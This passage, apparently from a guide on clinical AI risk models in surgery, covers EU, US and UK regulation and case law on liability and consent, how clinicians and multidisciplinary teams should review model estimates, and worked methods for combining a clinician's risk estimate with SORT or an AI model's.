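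Until then, the nearest thing to a legal duty of human oversight comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with stricter limits when the decision uses health data. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's probability score was itself such a decision when lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that sent every patient labelled "lower-risk" to a fast-track surgical hub without anyone reading the list. That argument is much weaker if a clinician reads the list and can change it, but approving 200 names in five minutes may not be enough to weaken it.

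### United States

American law asks first whether the software is a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and does not bind anyone. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
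2. It works from medical information about the patient, such as diagnoses and single test results, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, a law firm's commentary on the 2022 version, notes that the FDA then regarded risk probabilities and scores as specific outputs, which failed the third criterion and made software a device. The 2026 version is more lenient. In one of its examples, software estimates deaths and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning and shared decision-making, and a clinician reviews the result. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against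 such software, but it does intend to regulate a version that uses medical images or genomic data, and a version that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate escalation of care.

By that reasoning, American regulators would probably not actively regulate a model like the one from Leeds, which uses the planned procedure, demographics and medicines, if a hospital there used it to plan care. They would probably actively regulate a model that took in blood pressure readings during the operation and alerted the ward team.

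The fourth criterion comes closest to the idea of review used here. Clinicians cannot reproduce a random forest's calculations, and the FDA does not expect them to. It recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and how well it performed. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion even though its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program fails because clinicians cannot see which facts it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. A surgical model that displayed only "8%" would fail for the same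 reasons.

This criterion tests how the maker designed the product. It doesn't oblige any clinician to carry out the review, and a product can pass even if everyone at a hospital ignores the explanations.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear whether a model for emergency bowel surgery, where the team may have an hour or two, meets the criterion. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, so a vendor that moved its risk estimate from the surgeon's screen to the patient's online account could change the product's legal status without altering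 the model.

Hospitals are about to lose a second source of information about these models. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The HTI-5 rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes that requirement and the developer's duty to manage the tool's risks, and presents the change as deregulation. The trade journalist Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports the end of these "model cards". The government argued that clinicians rarely opened them during care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, and advises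 hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their contracts and again with every model update. That seems right. A vendor that wants to stay outside FDA regulation still has a reason to publish much of this information, but nobody checks it before the product goes on sale.

The federal non-discrimination rule applies whether or not the software is regulated as a medical device. Section 92.210, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Nearly every surgical risk model uses age and many use sex, so the duty covers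 nearly all of them. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the definition also includes non-automated tools, even a paper flowchart. A hospital therefore can't avoid the rule by going back to an older risk calculator.

The rule does not ban age as an input. Older patients die more often after surgery, so a model without age would underestimate their risk. The danger lies in how the hospital uses the estimate, for example if it refuses to operate on patients whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, and few people over 80 fall below it.

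Two changes since late 2025 have narrowed the surrounding law. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the same regulation that concern gender identity, though HHS (2026), the federal health department, told hospitals in June 2026 that the core protections remained in effect. In July the department removed liability for "disparate impact" from its separate regulations on race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that those regulations had covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. The duty to look for and reduce bias in decision tools still formally applies, but it is now doubtful how hard the department would pursue a hospital whose model underestimated risk for Black patients without anyone intending it.

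State laws add disclosure duties that vary widely. Texas has two such laws. One, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review the resulting records and tell patients they are using AI. The other, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a health service by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. California's narrower law, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A surgeon in Texas who uses an AI risk estimate should therefore tell the patient about it, but California's law does not require this of a surgeon who explains the estimate in person.

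### United Kingdom

Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European rules that are less strict about software. Under them, a manufacturer can often place a risk tool in class I and declare its conformity without an outside check. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, has proposed putting much medical software in higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor products on sale and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

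The English safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply alongside device law, whatever the product's class. Both remain in force while NHS England considers revising them. They bind organisations, so a consultant does not breach DCB0160 by misreading an estimate, but the standards can still matter in a claim. If a missing medicines list led to a falsely low risk estimate, the patient's lawyers will ask for the hazard log, and a log with no entry for missing data would be evidence against the hospital.

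The General Medical Council (GMC) applies its ordinary standards to individual doctors who use AI. They remain responsible for their decisions, must work within their competence and must be able to justify what they did. No GMC rule requires a doctor to follow a model or to overrule it. UK data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a significant decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data. As in the EU, a doctor's signature on a list they had not read would be weak evidence of involvement.

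### Liability for following or overriding an estimate

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused injury. In England the standard comes from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. *Bolitho* (1997) added that those doctors' opinion must stand up to logical analysis. American courts also compare the doctor with competent peers, usually relying on expert testimony.

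Courts have decided very little about clinical AI, and the leading judgments do not concern surgical risk models. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found about 50 American decisions on patient injuries involving software of any kind. In one of the closest to surgery, *Lowe v. Cerner*, a patient suffered brain damage after a gallbladder operation when an order entered in hospital software did not produce the oxygen monitoring his doctor wanted. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue in 2022, so a clinician's involvement does not automatically protect the maker.

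The 78-year-old woman with a bowel tumour illustrates the four possible cases. The model gives her a 4% risk of death, and she dies after the operation. Her death alone does not show that the estimate was wrong. An estimate counts as wrong here only if someone later finds a fault in the data or a calibration error across many patients.

If the anaesthetist followed a sound estimate, the family has little to sue over unless something else went wrong, because a bad outcome isn't itself negligence when the risk was stated correctly.

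If the anaesthetist followed the estimate and it was wrong, the main issue is whether a competent anaesthetist would have noticed. If the model was given "no heart failure" but the referral letter in front of the anaesthetist described heart failure, relying on the software is no defence. If the model was badly calibrated for all bowel surgery, no one could have seen that from one patient, so attention moves to the hospital's testing and to the maker. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that expressly treats software as a product, which should make claims against makers easier there.

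The third case is an override of an estimate that turns out to have been sound. Suppose the model gave 12%, the anaesthetist lowered it to 5%, and the woman went to an ordinary ward and died. This case looks the worst in hindsight. The legal test is whether the reasons were defensible at the time, so a note that she walked two miles a day and had an excellent exercise test would greatly help the anaesthetist's defence. Without a recorded reason, the anaesthetist would have to try to reconstruct one years later.

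In the last case, the anaesthetist overrides an estimate that was wrong, which usually prevents harm, so nobody has a claim. A patient can still be harmed if the clinician overcorrects. For example, a team that correctly distrusts a 4% estimate but then delays surgery for two months, until the tumour blocks the bowel, could be liable for the delay.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through similar combinations for drug treatment. They concluded that current law mostly protects doctors who give standard care, whatever the AI recommended, which encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned. This is legal scholarship, which no court has to adopt. Standard care also changes, and NICE already calls for a validated risk tool before surgery. A surgeon who assessed risk without one might therefore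 now find that harder to defend than using a tool and disagreeing with it.

Experiments with mock jurors give some evidence, but it is indirect because none of those described here involved surgical risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, participants did not favour doctors who rejected the advice to a comparable degree.

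*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested disagreement between radiologist and AI more directly. Its 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, about 73% found the radiologist liable if the AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if no AI was used. Telling participants the AI's error rates tended to reduce the share who found the radiologist liable. A hospital that keeps a record of its model's false-alarm rate therefore has useful evidence to show a jury.

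I would not carry these percentages over to a surgical case.

A missed bleed can be seen on the scan afterwards, but a patient's death does not show whether a 12% risk estimate was wrong. Participants also read short summaries and did not deliberate, and in England a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

Causation defeats many claims even when the care was poor. English law requires proof that better care would probably have prevented the injury, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused damages for the loss of a less-than-even chance of a cure. Suppose the woman's true risk was 8% on an ordinary ward and would have been 6% in critical care. The share of such deaths that critical care would prevent is:

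(8 − 6) / 8 = 25%

On those figures alone the claim fails, because critical care would have had to bring the risk below 4%. Evidence about how she died can change this, for instance by showing that she bled slowly overnight and that a critical care nurse would almost certainly have noticed. Some American states allow damages for a lost chance of survival, as Massachusetts has since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* in 2008.

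### Responsibility within a multidisciplinary team

An MDT is not a legal person, so a patient cannot sue it. NHS patients normally claim against the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence, while the GMC deals with doctors individually. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal rejected a single standard for a whole team and judged each doctor by the post he or she held. A junior doctor had mistakenly put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which gave misleading oxygen readings. He asked a registrar to check, and the registrar missed the mistake. The court held that the junior had met his duty by asking for help and that the registrar had been negligent.

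The same approach suggests how responsibility for a risk estimate would be divided. A nurse who notices that the estimate doesn't fit the patient and refers her to a consultant has probably done enough, but a consultant who then approves the estimate without opening the record has not. If a geriatrician tells the meeting that the patient is frail and the surgeon leaves this out of the consent discussion, the geriatrician is responsible for the assessment and the surgeon for the omission.

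The legal position of MDT members who have never met the patient is less certain. American courts have often found that informal advice to a colleague creates no duty to the patient, but Minnesota's Supreme Court held in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019) that a hospital doctor could owe a duty to someone he had discussed only by telephone. The MDT recommends treatment, but the treating clinician still has to decide with the patient whether to go ahead. The MDT should therefore name one person to resolve any disagreement about the estimate and explain it to her.

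### What the patient must be told

The leading UK case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. His shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The court declined to set a percentage threshold, so a 1% risk of losing her independence might be material to the woman with the tumour if she dreads a nursing home.

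A different test determines which alternative treatments a patient must be told about. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which treatments are reasonable options by applying the professional standard in *Bolam*. If responsible specialists would regard a stent as a reasonable option for this woman, her surgeon has to tell her about it, even if the model estimates that surgery carries a very low risk.

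Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require what doctors customarily disclose. State courts have also differed on numerical estimates. California's Supreme Court held in *Arato v. Avedon* (1993) that doctors did not have to give a man with pancreatic cancer his statistical life expectancy. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a surgeon had described the risk of a brain operation as about 2%, when evidence put it nearer 30% for a surgeon with his limited experience. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear the comparative figures. In the EU, national law governs consent.

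Whether the clinician must say that AI produced the estimate depends on the jurisdiction. Texas requires disclosure. The EU AI Act's duty to inform people applies to its list of high-risk uses, but not to medical devices as such. UK law has no specific rule, so the *Montgomery* test would probably apply, and most patients are likely to care more about the size of the risk than about how it was calculated. Cohen (2020) argued in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that existing American doctrine seldom requires doctors to disclose their use of AI. Still, disclosure takes only one sentence, so there is little reason to omit it, and the case for it is stronger when the estimate determines something the patient would notice, such as whether she gets a critical care bed.

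A disagreement between the team and the software can itself be material. If the software gives 4% and the team thinks 5%, a single figure of "about 4 or 5 in 100" is honest and enough. If the team thinks 8%, the patient might reasonably choose differently, and she should hear both numbers and the reason for the gap. The clinician should give the team's own figure first, because that is the one the team is relying on, and use the same time period and the same "out of 100" for both. For example:

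> "We think your risk of dying within 30 days of this operation is about 8 in 100. If 100 people like you had it, about 92 would be alive a month later. The hospital also uses a computer program that compares your records with those of past patients, and its figure is lower, about 4 in 100. We think your risk is higher because you have had two falls since the spring and have lost a lot of strength, and the program has no information about that. We can't be certain which figure is closer. To be careful, we would book you a critical care bed for after the operation. You could also have a stent to keep the bowel open, or no procedure at all. Either would avoid the risks of a big operation, but the cancer would still be there. What worries you most about these choices?"

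The clinician should then write down both figures, the reason for the difference and what the patient decided. If the patient asks the team not to use the software's estimate in her care, they can usually agree, because they have already made their own assessment.

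## Making an independent estimate and combining it with the model's

A clinician's own risk estimate is a check on the model only if the clinician writes it down before seeing the model's. People who have seen a number tend to move their own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants gave the AI's advice a weight of about 0.5 in their final estimates, whether it would have improved their own answer or made it worse. At that weight, an anaesthetist who would have put a patient's risk of death at 8% but saw the model's 4% first would write about 6%. Anyone reading the record later would think she and the model had roughly agreed.

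Software can require clinicians to enter their own estimate before they see the model's. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a design called "delayed prediction", which hides the AI's output until the user enters a preliminary choice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used such an interface for X-rays. Participants marked the features they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. They then gave a final diagnosis and confidence rating, so the researchers could separate each person's own judgement from a later change of mind. A surgical version needs little more than a box for the clinician's estimate, which locks when the model's appears, and another for the final figure.

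Three participants in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* wanted an exception for urgent situations such as sepsis, so that clinicians would see a high-risk prediction immediately. That is reasonable for a patient who is deteriorating, but in most emergency surgery clinicians have time to write down their own estimate first, since it takes a few seconds.

Hiding the estimate from the consultant is harder when it determines who gets reviewed. If the hospital sends everyone with an estimated risk of 5% or above to a consultant-led clinic, the consultant can guess that a patient there is in that group. The clue is weaker if the clinic also sees patients whom nurses refer for other reasons. If it doesn't, the hospital should record that the consultant knew the risk group.

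### Producing the figure

The clinician starts by naming the outcome and the time span, and both must match the model's. An estimate of the risk of death within a year can't be used to check a model that predicts death within 30 days.

The next step is to find the base rate, which is how often the outcome follows this operation in general. The hospital's own figures are the best source. If it has none, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020) is a rough starting point. It counted deaths in hospital within 30 days among 22,631 adults who had inpatient surgery in the UK, Australia and New Zealand in 2017.

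| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elective (planned) | 12,061 | 32 | 0.3% |
| Expedited | 3,311 | 41 | 1.2% |
| Urgent | 6,617 | 157 | 2.4% |
| Immediate | 642 | 87 | 13.6% |
| Gynaecology and urology | 4,309 | 12 | 0.3% |
| Orthopaedics | 6,772 | 84 | 1.2% |
| Gastrointestinal | 4,472 | 88 | 2.0% |
| Vascular | 674 | 29 | 4.3% |

The urgency rows combine all specialties, and the specialty rows combine planned and emergency operations, so no row exactly fits a planned bowel resection. Suppose that, in the hospital's own records, 2% of patients die within 30 days of planned surgery for bowel cancer.

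The clinician then adjusts the group's risk for the patient by comparing her with others having the same operation. For the 78-year-old woman, the tumour is no reason to go above the group's 2%, because everyone in the group has one. Her age counts for less than it would among all surgical patients, since many people with bowel cancer are old. But she has had two falls since the spring and has lost a lot of strength. The anaesthetist judges that this makes her odds of dying about four times the group's. Odds of 2 to 98 become 8 to 98, which is a risk of 7.5%, and the anaesthetist writes "8%, death within 30 days" with the two reasons beside it.

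The factor of four is a judgement. Another anaesthetist might choose two and write 4%, which is one reason to record the base rate and the adjustment as well as the result.

A clinician who cannot defend a single number can give a risk group instead. Wong and colleagues offered six: under 1%, 1–2.5%, 2.6–5%, 5.1–10%, 10.1–50% and over 50%. Groups like these work well if their boundaries match the hospital's thresholds, though the 10.1–50% group is very wide.

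### How accurate surgeons are without help

*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided judgement, with 33,657 patients. Eight studies measured how well surgeons ranked patients by their risk of death around the time of the operation. The AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and five of the eight were below 0.80. Surgeons were worse at ranking patients by their overall risk of complications, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.78 in the studies of complications around the time of the operation.

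Surgeons usually overestimated the risk of death. In five of the six studies with usable figures, they predicted between 1.5 and 2.2 times as many deaths as occurred. The exception was a study in which surgeons judged 30 written cases without seeing the patients.

Surgeons may overestimate risk partly because they are thinking further ahead than 30 days. In one study of 5,099 heart surgery patients, surgeons predicted each patient's risk of death without being given a time span. Their predicted death rate was 1.64 times the actual rate at 30 days, but 0.76 times the rate at one year. Specifying the time span doesn't fully correct the overestimation. When researchers asked surgeons about 30 days and one year separately for patients having a leg amputation, consultants still predicted 1.8 times as many 30-day deaths as occurred. High estimates may also prompt extra care that prevents some deaths,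 which would explain part of the gap.

Risk tools generally did better than surgeons. In all nine studies that compared the two at predicting deaths, at least one tool was more accurate. Where tools outperformed surgeons, their AUROCs were 0.05 higher on average. The design of some comparisons favoured the tools. Researchers sometimes tested a new tool on the same patients they had used to build it, and one such tool lost its statistically significant lead when tested on other patients. Some studies also gave surgeons only a written summary, so the surgeons couldn't use anything they would have noticed in person.

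Only two of the tools used AI. POTTER, a model for emergency surgery, had an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting death, compared with 0.84 for surgeons. The other, AiTOR, was worse than a surgeon at ranking patients by their risk of major heart complications, but that test included 25 patients and one surgeon.

Across five studies, combining the surgeons' predictions with a tool's gave an AUROC that was on average 0.07 higher than the surgeons' alone and 0.04 higher than the tools' alone. Yang and colleagues describe these effects as generally small. In one of the five studies, the researchers tuned and tested their combination on the same patients.

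Experience seems to help, but not reliably. Three studies found that consultants ranked patients better than trainees did. In the amputation study, for example, the AUROC for 30-day death was 0.79 for consultants and 0.70 for trainees. A fourth study found the opposite for complications, with AUROCs of 0.76 for consultants, 0.82 for senior registrars and 0.85 for junior registrars, although just 24 surgeons made 92% of the predictions. Surgeons in that study also learned what had happened to their patients and then made predictions for a new set. Their AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.90, a larger gain than the difference between any two grades. This single result suggests that surgeons can improve when they are shown their patients' outcomes.

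The evidence on emergencies comes from three studies whose results partly conflict. In one, surgeons ranked patients by risk of complications better in planned than in urgent surgery (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.65). In another, surgeons overestimated risk by 29% in planned operations and underestimated it by 21% in emergencies. In the third, they overestimated the risk of death in both, but by more in planned operations. A hospital that routinely lowers its surgeons' estimates because surgeons tend to overestimate risk could make its emergency estimates dangerously low.

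### SORT combined with clinical judgement

The largest test of a combination is the study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 274 hospitals. For one week in each country, it included nearly all adults having surgery with a planned overnight stay, apart from obstetric patients. Before each operation, the team chose one of the six risk groups for death within 30 days and recorded how it had chosen. Of the 22,631 patients, 317 died. The researchers compared judgement with SORT, the conventional risk calculator, in the 17,845 patients whose teams had used only clinical judgement, the ASA class or both. Of these patients, 188 died.

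| Method | AUROC for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | 0.886 (0.858–0.914) |
| SORT | 0.900 (0.877–0.923) |
| Both combined | 0.920 (0.899–0.940) |

Clinicians' judgement and SORT ranked patients by risk about equally well, and both predicted too many deaths. Combining them was reliably better than using either alone. The combination improved on judgement mostly by correctly moving patients to a lower risk.

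The combined formula is another logistic regression:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = −6.403 + 0.0403 × S + C

R is the combined risk of death and S is SORT's estimate in per cent. C depends on the risk group the clinician chooses. It is 0 for "under 1%", 1.487, 2.365, 3.074 and 4.156 for the next four groups, and 5.028 for "over 50%".

To use it for the 78-year-old woman, the team first needs her SORT estimate. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* (Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the full equation, which starts at −7.366 for every patient. If her operation is planned and her ASA class is III, the equation adds 1.411 for the ASA class, 0.667 for cancer, 0.777 for being aged 65 to 79, 0.712 for a high-risk specialty and 0.381 for a very major operation. The total is −3.418, which corresponds to a risk of 3.2%. If the surgeon recorded the operation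 as "expedited" instead of planned, the equation would add another 1.236 and the estimate would rise to 10%, so the team should check that entry.

With a SORT estimate of 3.2%, the combined risk depends on the clinician's group as follows:

| Clinician's estimate | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.2% |
| 1–2.5% | 0.8% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.0% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.9% |
| 10.1–50% | 10.7% |
| Over 50% | 22% |

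The anaesthetist's 8% falls in the 5.1–10% group, so the combined risk is 3.9%. In most rows, the combined risk is below the clinician's own range because the clinicians usually overestimate risk and the formula corrects for this.

The clinician's group also affects the result far more than SORT does. Moving from the 2.6–5% group to the 5.1–10% group doubles the odds of death. The middle half of patients in the study had SORT estimates between 0.2% and 1.6%, and moving from the bottom to the top of that range raises the odds by only 6%. So for most patients, SORT does little except rank people whom clinicians have put in the same group. That may account for part of the gain in AUROC, and clinicians might have achieved some of that gain with a finer scale.

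The study has other weaknesses. The researchers tested the formula by resampling the patients used to fit it, which is weaker than testing it on new patients. They also didn't hide other information from the clinical teams, so some "unaided" estimates may have drawn on a score. Among 4,751 patients whose teams had openly used other tools, the teams' AUROC was 0.88, about the same as in the main group.

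Results from other patients are mixed. In the amputation study that Yang and colleagues reviewed, combining SORT with judgement gave an AUROC of 0.77, better than SORT's 0.72 but slightly worse than the consultants' 0.79. However, the combination predicted the total number of deaths most accurately, at 0.85 times the actual number, compared with 0.55 for SORT and 1.81 for the consultants. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* tested both versions on 212 pancreatic cancer operations by one surgical team. Both had an AUROC of 0.98 and predicted too few deaths. Only seven patients died, too few to determine whether adding the clinician's judgement helped.

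SORT is a conventional calculator with six inputs, so this evidence applies only indirectly to AI models. An AI model that uses the whole record may already reflect much of what the clinician knows, in which case the clinician's estimate would add less. The weights in this formula apply only to SORT, so a hospital shouldn't replace SORT's estimate with an AI model's.

### Combining an AI estimate with a clinician's

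For the woman with the bowel tumour, the AI model gives 4% and the anaesthetist's independent estimate is 8%. A simple way to combine them is to average them on the log-odds scale:

model: ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.18

anaesthetist: ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44

average: (−3.18 − 2.44) / 2 = −2.81

combined risk: 1 / (1 + e^2.81) = 5.7%

On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 20% to 33%, because each roughly doubles the odds. That suits surgical risks, most of which are low. The method also assumes that the model and the anaesthetist deserve equal weight.

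Other reasonable-looking methods give very different answers for the same patient:

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Average the two percentages | 6.0% |
| Average the log-odds | 5.7% |
| Correct the anaesthetist's usual overestimation, then average the log-odds | 4.5% |
| Treat the two estimates as separate evidence, starting from a base rate of 2% | 15% |
| Average the log-odds, then multiply by 1.5 | 1.5% |

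People have long disagreed about whether to average percentages or log-odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for percentages with an example where exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, while averaging the percentages gives one third each. This objection to log-odds matters if a team predicts several outcomes, such as going home, going to a nursing home or dying. It matters less for a single yes-or-no outcome like death within 30 days, where the averaged chances of death and survival always add up to 100%.

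Averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging their log-odds when the estimates are 4% and 8%, but for 1% and 40% the results are 20.5% and 7.6%. With a gap that large, the team should find out why the estimates differ before averaging them. Either one of them is based on an error, or one reflects important information that the other doesn't.

The 4.5% in the table assumes that the hospital has compared its anaesthetists' past estimates with outcomes and found that they predict about 1.6 times as many deaths as occur. Dividing the anaesthetist's odds by 1.6 lowers her 8% to 5.1% before averaging. This adjustment is sensible if the hospital has the data, although the average error may not apply to this patient.

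The 15% comes from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds from the two estimates and divides by the odds at the base rate:

(4/96 × 8/92) / (2/98) = 0.178, which is a risk of 15%

This calculation assumes that the model and the anaesthetist used completely different information, and so had separate reasons to put her above 2%. But both know her age, diagnosis and operation, so the calculation counts those facts twice. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar use of Bayes' rule, in which a person picks an answer and the model gives probabilities. They proved that the combined prediction becomes more miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor, because the assumption of independence then fails. They found the same pattern in an experiment with people classifying images. A hospital that bought a better model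 and kept using this formula could therefore get worse combined estimates.

The 1.5% comes from a technique called extremising, which pushes an average away from 50%. The reasoning is that if several experts lean the same way for different reasons, the truth is probably further in that direction than their average. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a one-parameter formula of this type using data from more than 1,300 experts. For a rare outcome like surgical death, however, moving away from 50% means moving towards zero, which here puts the woman's risk well below both estimates even though both are above the base rate.

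The best long-term approach is to let local data set the weights:

combined log-odds = a + b₁ × (model's log-odds) + b₂ × (clinician's log-odds)

The hospital stores each pair of estimates, waits for the outcomes and fits a, b₁ and b₂ by logistic regression. The intercept a corrects the overall level of risk, as in recalibration, and the weights b₁ and b₂ allow for the overlap between the estimates. The simple average is the special case where a is 0 and both weights are 0.5. A hospital with only 40 deaths in 2,000 patients would get imprecise weights. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof that any non-trivial fixed rule for merging two calibrated predictions can do worse than both of them. The hospital therefore has to check any rule against outcomes, including the one it fitted.

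Until the hospital has enough data, averaging the log-odds is a reasonable default, as long as it adopts the rule in advance. Otherwise clinicians could pick whichever method supports what they already wanted to do. The woman's 5.7% is just above the hospital's 5% threshold, and the corrected 4.5% is just below it. The data aren't precise enough to support that distinction, so the team should treat her as borderline and decide on other grounds, such as whether she could get help quickly on an ordinary ward.

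### Counting the same fact twice

A clinician can also double count without using a formula, by adjusting a model's estimate for something the model already includes. ASA class is the clearest example. In SORT, the woman's risk of death would be 0.8% in class II, 3.2% in class III and 8.0% in class IV. Suppose the anaesthetist put her in class III because of her falls and loss of strength, which made her estimated odds of death about four times what they would be in class II. If the anaesthetist then doubles those odds because the woman is frail, the estimate rises to 6.2% and counts the same frailty twice.

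SORT relies heavily on one judgement, the anaesthetist's grading of the patient's fitness by ASA class. Semenas and colleagues tested SORT on 17,965 Swedish patients and found an AUROC of 0.91, while the ASA class alone reached 0.86. When an anaesthetist's estimate matches SORT's, they therefore agree partly because both depend on her earlier grading. If she has misjudged the patient's fitness, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

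The formula from Wong and colleagues largely avoids this problem because they fitted the weights for both estimates together, so the weights already reflect the average overlap. The clinician should enter an ordinary estimate that includes frailty, and shouldn't raise the combined result for frailty afterwards.

The overlap is harder to see in machine-learning models because clinicians' judgements enter them indirectly. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that orders for tests, consultations and closer monitoring show that somebody was worried. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models using full records.

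The size of the effect varies between models. An early version of a widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. In a similar test of an updated version, it fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. This evidence is indirect, but surgical models can have the same problem. If an anaesthetist worried about a patient orders a heart scan, and the model raises its estimate because of the order, the higher estimate doesn't confirm her concern.

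A model may even include information about the clinicians. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* describes an automated model built on records from across Florida, in which clinician-specific factors were among the important predictors. A reviewer who raises such a model's estimate because the surgeon has a high complication rate might be counting that rate twice.

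To avoid double counting, the reviewer needs the model's list of inputs. A model like the one from Leeds uses the procedure, demographics and medicines, but not falls, so the anaesthetist can reasonably adjust for the woman's falls. If the falls double her odds, the model's 4% becomes 7.7%. For SORT, the adjustment should be much smaller or zero, because her ASA class already reflects the falls. A model's inputs capture many facts only partly. A medicines list, for example, contains some information about heart failure, but doesn't show that she now gets breathless while dressing.

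### Keeping a language model's estimate independent

A clinician's opinion can also influence a language model's estimate. If an anaesthetist writes "I think her risk is about 8%" in the prompt, the model may change its answer because of that sentence, whereas SORT gives the same result for the same inputs, whatever the anaesthetist thinks.

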